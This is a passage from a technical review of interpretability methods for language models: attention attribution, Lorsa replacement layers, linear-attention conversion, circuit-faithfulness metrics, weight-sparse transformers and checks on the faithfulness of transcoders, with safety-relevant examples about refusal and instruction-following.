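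A more basic problem is that an explanation of a model's behaviour on one prompt may not predict its behaviour on the next. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined single heads across a broad range of text and found that their behaviour rarely matched what a narrow task had suggested. The head that selects multiple-choice answers had no multiple-choice questions among its strongest examples. It seems to pick out whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat. Another head links the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

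Their methods did explain an attention link that is hard to explain from the text alone. In a passage about Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The largest attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambian feature, which an earlier head had written to the position of the "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the weight to 0.08, which is consistent with the head responding to a country that doesn't fit the passage.

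Other researchers look for the relevant directions in query-key space without listing pairs of SAE features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits this space into a few low-dimensional parts in which matching queries and keys produce high scores. In language models, it finds parts for categories of meaning and for binding, which is how a model keeps track of what belongs with what. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* identifies low-dimensional signals that one component writes to a token and a later head reads, and that have a provable causal link to the attention pattern. Both methods use the original model's queries and keys, so they avoid one source of mismatch between stand-in and original.

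### Training simpler heads to replace the original ones

An attention head often performs several unrelated functions, some of which can be spread across multiple heads. This is attention superposition, the counterpart of superposition in the residual stream. It makes individual heads poor units of explanation, even when researchers can trace their attention scores well.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace each attention layer with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which does for attention roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP layer. A Lorsa layer has thousands of heads, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

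$$z_i^h=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}^h\,(w_v^h\cdot x_j),\qquad \text{Lorsa}(x)_i=\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{TopK}}z_i^h\,w_o^h$$

Here $A^h$ is a softmax pattern computed from Lorsa's own queries and keys, and $z_i^h$ is the head's activation. Only the $K$ most active heads at each position contribute to the output. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the original layer's.

| | Pythia 160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
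|---|---|---|
| Heads per layer, original | 12 | 32 |
| Heads per layer, Lorsa | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |

Each Lorsa layer has eight times as many parameters as the attention layer it replaces. Lorsa heads are about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In 24 comparisons using automated scoring, Lorsa scored higher in 6, SAEs scored higher in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. Some heads are very specific, such as one in Pythia that performs induction only for the word "you", which the original model splits almost equally between two heads. For "36+62=" in Llama, three Lorsa heads retrieve the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits from 4 to 6, and one to last digits from 6 to 8, and only 36 fits all three.

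Lorsa's attention pattern changes when a feature changes, unlike a frozen pattern. But Lorsa is trained only to match the layer's output, and He and colleagues report that its QK circuits are not simply copies of the originals. An explanation of why a Lorsa head attended to a word is therefore a hypothesis about the original model. The heads are also not fully separate, because each group of 64 or 128 shares one set of query and key weights. When He and colleagues gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions, performance dropped sharply. Most of the heads never became active, and some of the original output remained unexplained. Lorsa's errors resembled those of SAEs trained on the same layers, so both methods may fail to capture the same parts of the output.

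The training text is a further concern for safety work. He and colleagues used general pretraining text in passages of at most 256 tokens for Pythia and 1,024 for Llama. A system prompt and a few turns of conversation can easily be longer than that, so a head that carries a rule from the start of a chat to the end would have had no examples of this to learn from.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic also had trouble building replacement layers. In *Progress on Attention*, they got some interpretable heads but couldn't train the layers well. They had more success with multitoken transcoders, whose features move between positions using fixed mixtures of the original heads' patterns. When each feature was limited to a single head, two to four times as many features had to be active for the same error, which supports the idea of attention superposition. But a multitoken transcoder takes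 its patterns from the original model, so, like a frozen model, it can't explain them.

Jermyn and colleagues also trained pairs of query and key features to reproduce the original attention patterns directly. With the simplest kind of feature, they struggled to get the normalized error down to about 0.25 without making too many features active. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others they added. They ask readers to treat these results as preliminary, but the results suggest that matching a layer's outputs is easier than matching where it attends.

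The tools have still developed quickly. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reproduced the attention extension of attribution graphs on open models. In February 2026 He's group announced, in the documentation for its OpenMOSS software library *Llamascopium*, that it had combined Lorsa with transcoders to form complete replacement models. By April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) had announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone can generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, with a list of the query and key features behind each Lorsa head's attention. A complete replacement model has reconstruction errors from both attention and MLP layers, so the error-propagating test is especially important for it.

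### Converting a model to linear attention

Ordinary attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention avoids this by replacing $e^{q\cdot k}$ with a product $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is some function that turns a vector into a list of $m$ numbers:

$$o_i=\frac{\phi(q_i)^{\top}S_i}{\phi(q_i)^{\top}n_i},\qquad S_i=\sum_{j\le i}\phi(k_j)\,v_j^{\top},\qquad n_i=\sum_{j\le i}\phi(k_j)$$

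The model can update $S_i$ and $n_i$ as each token arrives, without revisiting earlier tokens. People usually convert models for speed. The converted model is only a little easier to interpret, because its attention weights still depend on products of queries and keys and change with every prompt.

The saving comes from compressing the earlier tokens into $S_i$. With $m=64$ and values of length 64, $S_i$ holds 4,096 numbers whether the text has a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand, while an ordinary head would store 12.8 million numbers for the longer text. If the text contains $N$ separate facts and later queries should each retrieve exactly one, the $N\times N$ table of weights must be zero everywhere except on its diagonal, which requires a rank of $N$. Linear attention builds this table by multiplying an $N\times m$ matrix by an $m\times N$ one, so its rank can't exceed $m$. A head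 with $m=64$ therefore can't keep more than 64 facts fully separate, a limit that the exponential in softmax removes.

Linear attention can also be less selective. The simplest approximation to $e^s$ is $1+s$, which is a valid linear attention formula as long as no score is below −1. If one token among 100 has a score of 5 and the rest have 0, softmax gives it 60% of the attention and the approximation gives it 6%. A better $\phi$ narrows the gap, and builders usually choose or train $\phi$ to imitate softmax. Many also keep softmax attention in some layers.

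Because the new layers behave differently at first, builders have to retrain the model, typically by training each new layer to match the old one's output and then fine-tuning the whole. Bradbury, Ashok and colleagues, in *Deterministic Continuous Replacement*, found that putting freshly initialised modules into a pretrained model destabilizes it. They blend the two outputs instead:

$$y=\alpha(t)\,y_{\text{original}}+\big(1-\alpha(t)\big)\,y_{\text{new}}$$

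The original's share $\alpha(t)$ shrinks on a fixed schedule. Kanavalau and colleagues removed LayerNorm in much the same way. Blending the two modules converged faster and matched the original more closely than switching between them at random. This result is about stable training and doesn't show which behaviours survive.

A converted model has a more serious weakness as a proxy than a frozen one. It can't show how the original formed its attention patterns, because the conversion replaced that mechanism and retraining may have shifted its function to other parts of the model. It might still predict what the original will do, but that has to be measured separately for each behaviour. The limit on $m$ applies to a single head, and a whole model can spread facts over many heads and layers, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine how much a given conversion will lose.

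Instruction-following looks like the behaviour most at risk. Suppose a system prompt forbids a medical assistant to recommend doses, and a patient asks for one 20,000 tokens later. The model has to retrieve a rule that appeared once, far back in the text, which a compressed memory does badly. Refusing to explain how to make a bomb may depend less on distant text, because the request is recent and the tendency to refuse comes from training. A converted model could therefore keep its general refusals but lose the ones its operator asked for. Short benchmark questions would not reveal this. A better test would place the same rule at different distances from the request and compare how often the original and converted models follow it. Calibration also needs testing on long documents, because a head that spreads its attention too widely could make the model less confident about facts in them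 without changing its confidence on short questions.

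## Cutting a model down to a circuit, or training a sparser one

Transcoders and linear attention change how a model's layers work. A circuit instead keeps only the few original parts that matter for one task. Researchers can extract a circuit from an existing model or train a new model to have small circuits.

### How researchers extract a circuit

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a narrow task and a number $m$ that measures how the model does on it. For "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", $m$ is usually the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
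2. Divide the model into parts, such as attention heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or SAE features.
3. Score each part by how much $m$ changes when another value $a'$ replaces the part's activation $a$. This change is the part's indirect effect, $m(x\mid a\leftarrow a')-m(x)$.
4. Keep the parts with large effects, replace all the others at once, and measure $m$ again.

The replacement can be zero (zero ablation), the part's average over some set of prompts (mean ablation), or its value on a different prompt, such as one with other names (resample ablation). The usual measure of success is

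$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which every part has been replaced. If the full model prefers "Mary" by 3.5, the circuit by 2.9 and the empty circuit by 0.5, faithfulness is $2.4/3.0$, or 80%. The ratio can exceed 100%, because the discarded parts may include some that favoured the wrong answer.

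### One circuit, several scores

In a made-up chat model, only two heads affect refusal. The score $m$ is the logit of "I", which would begin a refusal, minus the logit of "Sure". Head A adds 3 to $m$ on harmful requests and subtracts 3 on harmless ones. Head B adds 1 on any request. The circuit consists of head A, and the test prompts are all harmful, so the full model scores 4.

| Replacement value | Circuit | Empty circuit | Faithfulness |
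|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| Average over equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests | 4 | 1 | 100% |
| Value on a harmless request | 4 | −2 | 100% |
| Average over harmful requests only | 4 | 4 | Undefined |

Zero ablation counts head B's constant push towards refusal as part of the task, while the next two methods supply that push even when the circuit leaves out head B. In the last row, the average already contains the danger signal, so even the empty circuit refuses. A researcher who looked only at the refusal rate would think the circuit had passed.

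Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this kind of sensitivity in a well-known circuit for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's without subtracting an empty circuit's. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Replacing the discarded parts at every token also gave lower scores than replacing them only at the positions that the circuit left out. Cutting individual connections between parts, instead of replacing a part's whole output, gave much higher scores. The version that best matched the discoverers' hypothesis had a median score well over 100%. Using more prompts to compute the averages also raised the score.

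The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 89%. Dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging gives 138%, because the second prompt scores 200%. Miller and colleagues measured scores in the tens of thousands of percent on some real prompts. Because large errors in opposite directions can produce a good average, they recommend also checking the worst cases.

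Better measurement would not remove all of this disagreement, because the replacement value partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its true workings were known. One of its connections carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input, so the circuit needs that connection under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Three automatic search methods had seemed to get this model partly wrong, but they recovered its circuit perfectly once the correct circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search.

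### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, with pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They trained SAEs on the output of every attention and MLP layer and on the residual stream, then estimated each feature's indirect effect from gradients at ten points between its values on the two prompts. Like attribution graphs, the circuits could also include the SAEs' error terms.

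Fewer than 100 nodes (features and error terms) were enough to explain most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 to explain half. *RelP* (2025) reports the same contrast using the same SAEs but a different way of scoring features. The contrast may not hold generally, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) finds that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

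The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail is much less faithful, with a reported faithfulness of 0.21. It covers agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to match "athlete". To keep the labelling manageable, they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained. That score applies only to this circuit, but it is still hard to reconcile with the claim about 100 nodes. However, that claim rests on an average over four sentence types, and this one may be harder than most.

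Suppose the empty circuit has no preference between the two verb forms and the full model gives the right one 88% of the probability they share. A circuit scoring 0.21 would give it about 60%. Even this score depends partly on components outside the circuit, because Marks and colleagues left the embeddings and the first two of the model's six layers intact.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, had similar trouble with sentences that initially mislead the reader, such as "After the politician signed the bill was". Their two Pythia circuits, with 155 and 65 features, scored 0.20 and 3.48. They describe the 0.20 as on par with the agreement circuits, but the comparison is rough because they used zero ablation and averaged the ratio over examples, while Marks and colleagues used mean ablation and took a ratio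 of averages. The circuit that scored 3.48 probably lacks many features favouring the other reading. Getting close to 1 required many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than 1,000 in Gemma 2 2B, too many to label by hand.

A circuit this incomplete can still identify features that matter. When Hanna and Mueller changed a few of the features they had labelled, Pythia switched its preferred reading on a set of nearly 16,000 sentences, while changing random features had no effect. Marks and colleagues used a circuit to repair a classifier that was supposed to recognise professions but had learned to rely on gender. They examined the circuit's 67 features, judged 55 irrelevant to profession and removed them. The classifier's accuracy at identifying profession rose from 62% to 89%, and its accuracy at identifying gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance. These results support claims that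 certain features are involved in a behaviour, but claiming that nothing else is involved would require a faithfulness close to 1.

### What a circuit leaves out by construction

A circuit can score 100% on faithfulness and still lose behaviour that the task metric doesn't measure. Suppose a chat model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives "Canberra" a probability of 45%, "Sydney" 15% and "I", which would begin "I'm not sure", 40%. A researcher looks for the circuit that answers the question, using as the metric $m$ the logit of "Canberra" minus the logit of "Sydney". A part that only raises the logit of "I" has no effect on $m$, so pruning removes it. If the probability of "I" then falls to 1%, the circuit gives "Canberra" 74% and "Sydney" 25%. The ratio between them is still three to one, so $m$ is unchanged and faithfulness is 100%, even though the circuit almost never hedges.

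The same would happen to refusal, so its absence from such a circuit is not evidence about the original model. To study refusal, the researcher has to make it the task, for example by pairing harmful requests with similar harmless ones and measuring the logit of a refusal.

Pruning a model can distort its confidence even on the task the circuit was chosen for. Gao and colleagues found that their pruned models were often badly calibrated, so they fitted a scale and a shift to each model's final logits, though they say it is unclear whether this is principled in general. The finished circuit's confidence therefore comes partly from that fit and would be weak evidence about the original model's calibration.

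### Training a model with few weights

Gao and colleagues made their transformers sparse by setting all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero after every training update, so each neuron connected to only a small part of the residual stream. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

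They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a variable is a set or a string. For each task, an optimiser learned which nodes (neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to the residual stream) to keep, balancing fewer nodes against lower loss. Discarded nodes were fixed at their average value over the training text. The target loss was 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer.

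At the same pretraining loss, circuits from the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense one. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double quotes, and an attention head copies the quote type to the end of the string. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

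The circuit for closing nested lists also led to a correct prediction about new inputs. It estimates nesting depth by averaging a bracket signal over the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A prediction that holds in the dense models is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a small circuit is. However, Gao and colleagues interpreted only three tasks by hand, including this one, and chose them because the circuits looked simple.

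*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examines single weights without first choosing a task. The study set each sampled weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. It then tested whether the rule worked on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' sparse model passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Most of the sparse model's weights therefore still lack a simple explanation of this kind.

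If the total number of parameters is fixed, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, partly because GPUs are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. They expect that sparse models will probably never match frontier models.

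### When pruning invents a circuit

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible task of choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can apparently assemble a behaviour from parts that the model uses for something else.

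Other circuits did a real task differently from the original model. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The pruning examples always had one man and one woman, so a circuit could choose correctly by using the first person's gender or the opposite of the second's. The original model chose correctly 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs, which differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data, produced circuits that were almost always wrong on those sentences. A refusal circuit found from a narrow set of prompts could fail in the same way, matching every refusal in the set but behaving differently on a new kind of request.

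LayerNorm made very small circuits easier to find. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm divides by a smaller $\sigma$ and amplifies the remaining signal. Fixing $\sigma$ at the original model's values prevents this, but the circuits then have to be much larger. Fixing $\sigma$ also improved behaviour on the same-gender sentences in one model and worsened it in another.

These failures don't carry over directly to the published Python circuits, because the discarded nodes were handled differently. Drori set them to zero because that gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which Drori thinks might have been more faithful. But Gao and colleagues also report that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, in which any discarded node can take any value it has on ordinary text. A commenter on Drori's post suggests replacing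 random or deliberately difficult subsets of the discarded nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on the effects of one particular set of removals cancelling out.

### Bridges to an existing model

To link a sparse model to an existing dense one, Gao and colleagues trained it alongside the dense model, with a bridge before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge's encoder $f_i$ maps the dense activations $h_i^{d}$ to the sparse ones $h_i^{s}$, and its decoder $g_i$ maps back. Besides the ordinary pretraining loss, training minimises

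$$\sum_i\Big[\text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{d}),h_i^{s}\big)+\text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{s}),h_i^{d}\big)+\text{KL}\big(y^{d},y_i^{d\to s}\big)+\text{KL}\big(y^{d},y_i^{s\to d}\big)\Big]$$

NMSE is a normalised squared error, and $y^{d}$ is the dense model's output. $y_i^{d\to s}$ is the output of a hybrid that runs the dense model up to point $i$ and the sparse one from there on, and $y_i^{s\to d}$ is the reverse. The KL terms push the two models to reach the same stage of the computation at the same point, so that either can take over partway through. A four-layer model has 256 possible mixtures, but training covers only the hybrids that switch once.

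To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues found a channel in a four-layer sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark. They changed it from double to single and sent the change through the bridge to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are encouraging, though they come from two simple tasks. They show that a feature found in the sparse model can control the dense one, but not that the two models compute it in the same way.

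A bridge cannot reveal a behaviour that the sparse model never learned. The published models were trained only on Python code, so nothing in their training would have taught them to refuse. The same problem could arise in a sparse model bridged to a chat model, if the training text contained few refusals or the sparse model was too weak to learn when to refuse. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model on a narrow set of examples of refusal or deception, which would take less compute and supply the missing examples, but they leave this to future work. A researcher would have to check that such a model refuses before looking for a refusal circuit in it.

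## Checking that the stand-in works the same way inside

The bridge tests by Gao and colleagues did not show whether a sparse model and a dense one compute a feature in the same way. Several checks come closer to answering this, but each can miss faults that another would catch.

Suppose the original computes $|x|$, and a researcher compares it with a stand-in on the inputs −1, 0 and 1. A stand-in that computes $x^2$ would match on all three. The researcher could find the difference by trying the input 2, where the original gives 2 and the stand-in gives 4, or by slightly changing an input on which the two agree. Raising $x$ from 1 to 1.01 raises $|x|$ by 0.01 and $x^2$ by about 0.02. A stand-in that computes $\sqrt{x^2}$ would pass both of these tests, because it is the same function. But it squares $x$ and then takes the square root, while the original might just drop the minus sign. To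 find that out, the researcher would have to look at the intermediate value, or change it and see how the output changes.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that this problem became much more serious when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. An accurate, readable SAE is valid regardless of how the model computed its activations, but a transcoder can have a low error on ordinary text while computing a layer's output differently. Each transcoder imitates only one layer, which limits how much its computation can differ from the model's. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to match in memory after every step would probably be the same program. But Olah found that a transcoder can still get the computation wrong within a single layer.

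### New kinds of input

The simplest check is to run both models on inputs unlike the ones used to build the stand-in. Friedman and colleagues did this with two-layer transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the model must identify which type is still open, and they scored only pairs at least ten positions apart. The original models were perfect on familiar patterns of opening and closing, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than in training.

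Friedman and colleagues simplified the second attention layer, which finds the bracket that needs closing, in three ways. The first projects the queries and keys onto the few directions in which they vary most. The second replaces each query and key with the centre of the nearest cluster. They fitted both to 1,000 training strings. The third puts all the attention on the highest-scoring token and needs no data.

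With only 4 of the 32 dimensions left, the stand-in made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of familiar patterns. It often disagreed with the original on new patterns, which the original still handled almost perfectly. Clustering produced the same kind of gap, so either stand-in would have led a researcher to underestimate how well the original handles new patterns. The simplified vectors seem to preserve whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth but blur the exact depth.

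The highest-score rule made the opposite mistake by doing slightly better than the original on the test with deeper nesting. It matched the original on every other test. At unfamiliar depths, the original sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention but spreads too much over the others, and the rule removes that spread. This mistake would be more dangerous in a safety audit because the stand-in hides a weakness in the original.

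Similar gaps appeared in a more realistic task, predicting the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models on Java and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals consistently less on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement was no lower on Java with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next. The largest gaps came when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the text. Simplifying one head, which seems to perform induction, cut agreement on these characters to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Agreement on spaces and keywords fell much less.

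One reason for such gaps is that the features a model depends on may account for little of the variance in its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report an easy fact about a list of bits, the value of one bit, and a harder one, whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy fact accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the two directions of greatest variance reflected almost nothing else. A stand-in that kept only those two directions would have lost the harder fact. Features learned earlier also tended to account for more variance, so a stand-in could be more likely to miss behaviours added late in training, such as refusal. But the biases varied with the architecture and the optimizer,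 and the experiments did not include chat models.

Fitting a simplification to a wider range of inputs might close some of these gaps. But Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time, and they suspect that simplifying a whole circuit at once would widen the gaps. For a chat model, the equivalent of a deeper string might be a much longer conversation, or a request in a language that barely appeared in the transcoders' training text.

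### Comparing derivatives

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can acquire a mechanism that the original never had. The original is a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in a list:

$$y_i=|x_i|=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each $x_i$ is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. Trained on this data, the transcoder finds the right solution, with one feature for the positive side of each number and one for the negative side. Olah then made one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, appear repeatedly. With $p$ making up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature for it:

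$$y \mathrel{+}= p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

Here $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned constants. The feature detects $p$ and outputs $p$, so the transcoder has memorised an input that the original treats like any other. The penalty on active features causes this, because the correct solution needs three active features to handle $p$ and the memorised one needs only one. Memorisation increased with the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty.

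Comparing derivatives can expose this fault, though comparing outputs on $p$ can't. If $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, the memorising feature turns $(1,1,1)$ into $(1,1,1)$, as the original does. If the first number rises to 1.1, the original outputs $(1.1,1,1)$, but the feature outputs $(1.1,1.1,1.1)$ because it treats the three numbers as a single unit. The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each input, records all such effects. At $p$, the original's Jacobian is zero away from the diagonal, while the memorising feature's has nonzero entries throughout the block for the first three numbers.

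Olah therefore added a penalty for any difference between the two Jacobians:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2=\mathbb{E}_v\,K\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}v-J_{\text{TC}}v\|_2^2$$

The left-hand side adds up the squared differences over every entry. This would take a lot of computation in a real model, since the Jacobian of one MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has about 590,000 entries for each token. The right-hand side has the same value on average, for a suitable constant $K$, but takes much less computation because it needs only the effect of moving the input in one random direction $v$. With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, but the ordinary features for the first three numbers still pointed in slightly wrong directions.

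A transcoder can artificially lower this penalty by using features with large weights that are only just active. These features change the Jacobian a lot while adding little to the output or the sparsity penalty. A transcoder also shouldn't match a real model's Jacobian perfectly. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, activating that feature makes the layer slightly more sensitive to the others, and Olah sees no reason to copy these side effects. Olah asks readers to treat the note as very preliminary, and it covers a single layer with a known solution.

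The conditions for memorisation are common, though. Web text repeats the same licences and cookie notices many times, and chat data probably contains many near-identical refusals. A transcoder trained on such data could plausibly learn a single feature for an entire stock refusal, even if the original model builds it from more general parts. Removing duplicates from the training text would be a sensible precaution.

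### Checking the steps in between

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom to depart from the original, because its early features can write directly to the outputs of later layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested whether this lets it skip steps. They built a network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

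$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer computes $i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The calculation therefore takes two steps, and removing the second layer's neuron leaves the network with no answer.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it never activated any second-layer features. Instead, it used its first-layer features as a lookup table. Each of the four inputs that make the whole expression true had its own feature, which wrote the final answer directly. An attribution graph drawn from this CLT would show a one-step calculation. Separate transcoders trained on each layer of the same network recovered the network's actual second step.

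To see what the difference could mean in practice, consider a one-step version with four features, one for each choice of signs:

$$i'=\sum_{\pm,\pm}\text{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3\big)$$

| a, b, c, d | Two-step original | One-step version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5, −1.5, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two versions agree on all 16 allowed inputs. On the last row, which is outside that set, the original gives the wrong answer because a very large difference between a and b makes up for c and d being equal. The one-step version doesn't have this flaw, so studying it would never reveal that the original does.

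The CLT's training objective encourages such shortcuts because it penalises a feature for being active but adds little penalty for writing to further layers. TopK adds none. The tanh penalty depends on the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined together. Four vectors of length 1 have a joint length of 2, while four separate features with one such vector each would have a total length of 4. Extending an early feature therefore adds less penalty than activating a new one in a later layer, even if the later layer does its own computation.

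Applying the penalty to each layer's decoder separately would remove this reduction, but one researcher who tried it on Qwen-3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Letting features write only to the next few layers might prevent the longest shortcuts, and training would take less compute.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Lange and colleagues trained often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had roughly equal numbers in each layer. Lange and colleagues also found that in Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT features' contribution to the most likely next token came from the first two layers, while the contribution from per-layer transcoder features built up steadily across layers.

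Lange and colleagues also traced how Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a line from the MIT software licence. In the per-layer graph, features for words related to selling combine with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were also active in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these features in the CLT, whose graph looks like pure memorisation, whereas the per-layer graph suggests that the model applies general grammar to a memorised text.

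This evidence is indirect. Nobody knows how Gemma completes the licence, so the CLT could be right and the per-layer transcoders could be showing steps that Gemma doesn't take. CLTs are also meant to merge a feature that persists across many layers into one, which partly explains a concentration of features in early layers. To tell a persistent feature from a skipped step, a researcher can block what the earlier layer passes to the later one in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the layers merely reinforce the same feature, and break if the later layer transforms what it receives. Lange and colleagues recommend this test, but so far they have the answer only for the toy network.

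Shabalin and Piotrowski add some preliminary support from two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. But a feature that several layers build together would also not resemble any single neuron, so this result is inconclusive.

### Whether a different mechanism matters

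Some researchers doubt that a different mechanism is a problem in itself. One critic of the toy experiment wrote that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and asked for a demonstration on inputs other than 1 and −1. The reply was that two mechanisms can differ even if they produce the same output for every input, as when one program multiplies by repeated addition and another by the method taught in schools.

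A stand-in with the wrong mechanism can still be useful for prediction, but tests rarely cover every input that matters, and accurate results on the tested inputs give researchers false confidence about the rest. Researchers also can't use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that replaces calculations with lookup tables to find out whether the original model calculates an answer or remembers it, however accurate the CLT's outputs are. Nor can they rely on it to plan edits to the original, because an edit based on a step that exists only in the stand-in will not have the predicted effect.

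### Retraining the stand-in and comparing it with neurons

If a transcoder feature reflects something real in the original, training the transcoder again from a different random start should usually find it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on one MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if the other run had one whose encoder and decoder vectors both pointed in nearly the same directions (a cosine similarity above 0.7). They also counted neuron features, which match a single neuron of the original equally closely. These are the counts for TopK transcoders with 64 active features:

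| Size of dictionary | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

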